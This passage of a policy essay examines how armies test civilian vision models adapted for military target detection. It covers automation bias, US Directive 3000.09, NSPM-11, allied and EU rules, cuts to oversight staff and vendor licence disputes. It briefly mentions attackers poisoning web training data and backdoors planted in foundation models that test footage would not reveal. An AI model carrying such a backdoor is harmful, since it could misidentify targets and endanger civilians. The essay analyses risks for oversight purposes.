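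People also behave differently when they have a machine's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, against 97% for those without an aid. Some also followed wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Trained analysts may do better than students in a laboratory, but the important similarity between their tasks is that the information needed to catch the error is on the screen.

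Too little trust is also a problem. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers worse at judging AI advice, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and didn't test any course.

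An army should measure how often its analysts catch errors rather than assume a rate. It can plant known errors among real detections and count how many the analysts reject when they are working at a wartime pace and are as tired as they would be in war. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring automation bias and algorithm aversion, but says that measures of how people and machines work together are still developing. It also warns that good outcomes in a few tests aren't enough, because the team may have reached the right decision for a bad reason.

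The assurance case should include results from tests of how well analysts catch errors planted among the model's detections. If analysts reject 80% of planted errors with ten seconds per image, the result supports relying on review at that pace, but not on review by an officer who approves each detection in one second.

### The comparison with unaided soldiers

Supporters of these models reasonably reply that soldiers also mistake tractors for tanks and aren't required to pass 10,800 trials. An army that refuses an imperfect model may be left with something worse, so a standard that no model can meet could lead to deaths, including those of civilians.

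Under AMLAS, a model can be judged against human performance. Paterson and colleagues suggest a careful and competent human driver as one possible standard for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins and colleagues describe a comparison in which eight specialists and a model sorted the same retinal scans. The model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times. But the specialists differed from one another, and Hawkins and colleagues note that a single human standard may not exist.

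The published comparison for Maven, 84% for soldiers against about 60% for the model, can't show whether the model deserves trust without details of the test. A proper test would compare soldiers alone with soldiers using the model, since that is the choice an army usually faces. Testing the model alone as well would show whether the soldiers add anything to it. Testers would assign soldiers to the groups at random, give them the same footage and total time, and report misses and false alarms separately for each condition. The soldiers working alone should keep their usual aids, such as maps and radio reports, so that the test doesn't handicap them.

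Such a test is large but possible. Detecting a fall in the miss rate from 16% to 12% with reasonable reliability takes about 1,200 independent encounters per group. The test also needs many soldiers, because judgements by the same person aren't independent, just as frames from the same video aren't.

A lower error rate with the model than without it wouldn't settle whether to use it, because a faster system makes more decisions. If soldiers working without the model misidentify 5% of 100 vehicles a day, they make five errors, but if soldiers using it misidentify 3% of 1,000, they make 30. The model's errors may also repeat, because every drone with the same weights is likely to make the same mistake about the same kind of bus until someone notices, whereas different soldiers make different mistakes.

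## What military rules and developers require

An army that fields a repurposed civilian model usually has to produce the evidence that it works on a battlefield. None of the main military rules requires the model's developer to do so. Open licences include no guarantee of performance, and a contractor that adapts the model has to do only what its contract requires. The rules for armies also have gaps. Under the main American directive, the same detector can need realistic testing in one system but not in another.

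### The same detector in different systems

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and point out potential targets. The requirements for a detector therefore depend on the kind of system it runs on.

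| Where the detector runs | Testing under the directive | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone that flags vehicles for an analyst | None | None |
| Armed drone whose operator selects each target | Realistic tests, and new tests after changes | None |
| Armed drone that selects targets itself | Realistic tests, and new tests after changes | Before development and again before fielding |

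Senior approval requires three top officials to agree, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships are exempt.

Under the definition of a target group, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. A drone ordered to attack any T-72 it finds is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the type, because its recognition software determines which vehicles it hits.

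Both kinds of weapon have to work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The directive's definition of failure includes decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, so a service can't excuse an attack on a wooden launcher by saying the detector worked as designed. Testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data, which would help against newly striped trucks. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum error rate, which leaves open whether a service needs 59 trials or 10,800.

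After the first operational tests, any change to the system needs appropriate testing to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The services must also monitor whether changes in the operational environment call for more tests, which directly addresses distribution shift, at least in principle. An autonomous weapon that already has senior approval needs a new approval if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier review. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Replacing the model would probably count, but fine-tuning it on 300 winter photographs might not.

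The directive also calls for data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but an army can't audit CLIP's training images. The directive is unclear about whether this requirement covers the original developer's images or only those a contractor added.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, though the waiver clause doesn't mention the testing requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, and Breaking Defense reported that experts saw no major new limits on development in it. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to judging a vision model. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declines to comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell how many test images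 an approval rested on.

### Decision-support tools

Maven Smart System recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, so the directive doesn't clearly apply to it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that cues targets to operators or prioritises them, but only when it is part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead.

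CSIS has the better argument on vision errors. If a detector labels a bus as a rocket launcher, the bus is in similar danger whether the label guides a missile directly or appears on a map read by a hurried officer. An officer with enough time might catch the mistake, but that needs to be tested and does not justify exempting the detector from testing.

The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, whatever kind of software recommends the target. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Emelie Andersin argues that a reported 20-second check of each recommended target could not satisfy this duty. Those targets came from Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people on data such as their communication patterns, so the case isn't evidence about vision models, but her legal argument applies to them too.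 The law doesn't specify how many images a developer must test.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, along with guidelines for buying new ones. The requirement applies whether or not a model is part of a weapon.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI throughout defence and intelligence, including decision support. It directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, make sure it suits its intended use, and test it. It doesn't require developers to disclose their training data.

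The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". No set of tests could show that a vision model meets this definition in full, because the conditions outside the intended ones are unlimited. A tester could measure something narrower, such as how far accuracy falls when a model trained on summer images is given winter ones.

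Another clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That would stop a supplier from quietly replacing a hosted model after the army has tested it.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and called for standard testing methods by early October. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the January 2023 version of the directive as the most recent, and no later version appears to be public. Some of the testing methods may stay classified.

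US Senator Gallego warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid rewrite of the directive could speed up fielding and shorten testing (Gallego, 2026). He wrote before the new text existed, so his letter isn't evidence that testing has become weaker. The memorandum requires an annual review of the directive, which could also strengthen testing if officials used it to add lessons from failures in the field.

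### British, NATO, international and EU rules

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI in defence, covers decision-support tools as well as weapons. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the current version dates from November 2024 and sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". Under the publication, assurance continues throughout a system's life, which implies retesting after changes. It sets no general error rate for vision models and doesn't oblige suppliers to publish their training data.

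NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI apply to more than weapons. They commit members to well-defined uses and to testing within those uses throughout a system's life. A detector moved from a desert to a forest arguably has a new use and needs new tests. The principles call for transparent sources but don't require anyone to hand over training images. They are political commitments, so a member that skips the tests faces no penalty under them.

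Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, state parties that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones.

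Article 36 doesn't mention realistic tests, retesting or training data. But a lawyer can hardly judge whether a weapon can distinguish tanks from tractors without knowing how often it confuses them in the conditions where it will be used. Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support tool counts as a means or method of warfare, and states rarely publish their weapons reviews.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, modified or not and whoever supplies them. It therefore does not require armies to provide any of this evidence, for weapons or for decision support. A face recognition product can be subject to strict duties under the Act when police use it and exempt when soldiers use it.

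The EU AI Act still applies to models sold for civilian use. Developers of large general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training content, which an army can read. But the summary won't show whether a particular photograph of a T-90 was in the training set, and small detectors such as YOLO probably don't count as general-purpose models.

### Fewer people to check the models

Directive 3000.09 relies on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee test standards, judge results and decide what data to collect after the first operational tests. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered that office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The cut leaves fewer independent people to find fault with the tests, though it doesn't halve the number of tests, because the individual services do most of the testing themselves.

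Staff who investigate civilian harm have faced even deeper cuts. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in March 2026 that Hegseth had cut the workforce of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%. The team that assesses civilian casualties at US Central Command, which ran the campaign against Iran, shrank from ten people to one.

These investigators matter for vision models because they are among the few people who establish what a strike hit. Without them, a bus that a detector labelled as a launcher may stay in the records as a launcher, and the error can end up in the next training set. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by the US in 38 days. If 1% of those strikes led to a credible report of civilian harm, one person would have 130 cases to assess.

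Maven is expanding at the same time. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, reported that Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg had signed a memo in March making it a "program of record", an established programme in the Pentagon's regular budget. The memo also pushed for adoption in every branch of the armed forces by September. This status may bring more formal requirements and steadier funding for testing, but it isn't evidence that the models are accurate, and each new branch brings its own sensors, locations and targets.

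The June memorandum leaves this checking mostly to the armed forces. It makes the chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI, as Nguyen and Horowitz discuss in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Commanders know the mission better than a regulator would, but they are also under pressure to field systems quickly and may have to report that a system they wanted doesn't work.

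### What developers permit and promise

A developer's licence can permit military use of a model without guaranteeing that the model works. OpenAI released CLIP under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that allows any use, including military use, but supplies the software "as is", with no warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose. RT-DETR and D-FINE use the Apache licence, which has a similar disclaimer. If one of these models labels buses as tanks, the army will find it hard to hold the developer responsible. A contractor can promise more, but the army has to negotiate for a promise specific enough to test, such as a maximum miss rate on drone footage the contractor hasn't seen.

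OpenAI's model card for CLIP describes the model's limits and is much more cautious than the model's licence. The card puts every deployed use out of scope, and it rules out surveillance and face recognition however well the model performs. Even for limited uses, such as searching a closed set of images, it advises thorough in-domain testing with a fixed list of classes. But the card isn't a contract, and the licence doesn't require an army to follow it.

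Some open-weight licences restrict military use. Meta's policy for its Llama models bans it, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. The exception had no effect on the models' accuracy.

A developer that hosts its own model has more control, which led to an open dispute in 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Hegseth told the Pentagon in January to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of the Maven system, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. Klare reports that it barred Anthropic from military work and recruited OpenAI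 and others to replace it. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

The government is reasonably concerned about soldiers depending on a tool that a company can switch off during a battle. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" doesn't ensure that the model is reliable for every such use. The law doesn't prohibit an analyst from using a detector trained on summer images in winter, even if it misses half the tanks. If a developer excludes a use because it doubts that the model can do the job, the exclusion is also a warning, and removing it from the contract doesn't make the model more reliable.

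### Separate military models or adapted commercial ones

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial foundation models. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. Much of their case concerns security and privacy. Personal data in commercial models could help an opponent find and target people, and attackers could plant harmful examples in the web data that developers use for training.

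The reliability argument against commercial foundation models rests on traceability, meaning a record of everything that went into a system during its development and manufacture. Safety-critical engineering normally requires such a record, but these models lack one for both their data and the people who labelled or rated it. This weakness makes their test scores harder to trust.

But a traceable model isn't necessarily accurate. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that models built only for military use would still share the inaccuracies of neural networks, and they leave open whether such models would be more accurate. Years of military drone video from the Middle East didn't prepare Maven's models for Ukrainian snow, which supports this concession. But Khlaaf and colleagues' claim that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution" is too strong. Stein and colleagues'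 detector was less accurate on camouflaged vehicles but still identified many of them, even though its fine-tuning images showed none.

Insulating military models from commercial ones could also make them less accurate. Van Woerden and colleagues needed only a few hundred military photographs to adapt a CLIP-type model, while an army training a model from scratch would almost certainly need far more labelled images to match the result. A very large military could perhaps collect enough, but a small one probably couldn't. A cheaper way to address part of the concern is to keep the commercial model and insulate only the test footage, though this wouldn't reveal a backdoor that an attacker had planted in the original training data.

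Defence officials argue for AI tools mainly on the grounds of speed. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called it "revolutionary" to identify a target and act on it in one system. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds. Neither statement includes an error rate. The White House maintained that all 13,000 targets in Iran were legitimate, but news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. The number of targets struck can't settle that dispute, because it would include any wrongly identified buildings.

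Officials respond to concerns about errors by saying that people review every target. Careful review seems possible if an army employs enough analysts. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take 57 hours, or about seven analysts working eight-hour shifts. The first day, with more than 1,000 targets, would have needed about 21 analysts. At 20 seconds per target, one analyst could have reviewed 1,000 in under six hours, but with much less chance of catching a mistake. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality". Without figures for how long reviewers spent and how many errors they caught, it isn't possible to check whether the officials' assurance or Amaral's concern is justified.

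*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) focuses more on whether rival states can detect military use of these models than on whether armies should use them. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, argues that a general model is hard to classify as civilian or military because fine-tuning it for a new purpose costs so little. An inspector would learn more from the fine-tuning data than from the original training data, which are larger and more general.

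Hickey also counts testing, military hardware and staff training among the costs of converting a civilian model, and these are much higher than the cost of fine-tuning. An army that skips the tests can therefore convert a model very quickly, and a rival would struggle to tell a working system from an untested one. Hickey judged in 2024 that the models then available lacked the robustness and reliability for many military contexts. Models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement needs retesting, but testing a model still costs much more than adapting it.

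Hickey proposes measuring how civilian progress carries over to military use with a conversion rate, the percentage gain in military capability divided by the percentage gain in civilian capability. For detectors, this rate is too unstable to be much use. RT-DETR R101 scores 1.5% higher than YOLO11 X on COCO and 20% higher on the STORE footage, a rate of about 13. On the stricter score, RT-DETR is slightly worse on COCO but 7% better on STORE, so the rate is negative. A rival that inferred an army's battlefield accuracy from public benchmarks could be badly wrong in either direction.

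Hickey proposes that states evaluate one another's models, much as the Open Skies Treaty let its members conduct unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory. An opponent that evaluated a battlefield detector would learn which nets and weather defeat it. Hickey acknowledges that states will hesitate to share sensitive results and suggests starting among allies. Allies that use the same public model would have a practical reason to agree, because one country's winter footage could reveal a failure that a country without snow could not test for.
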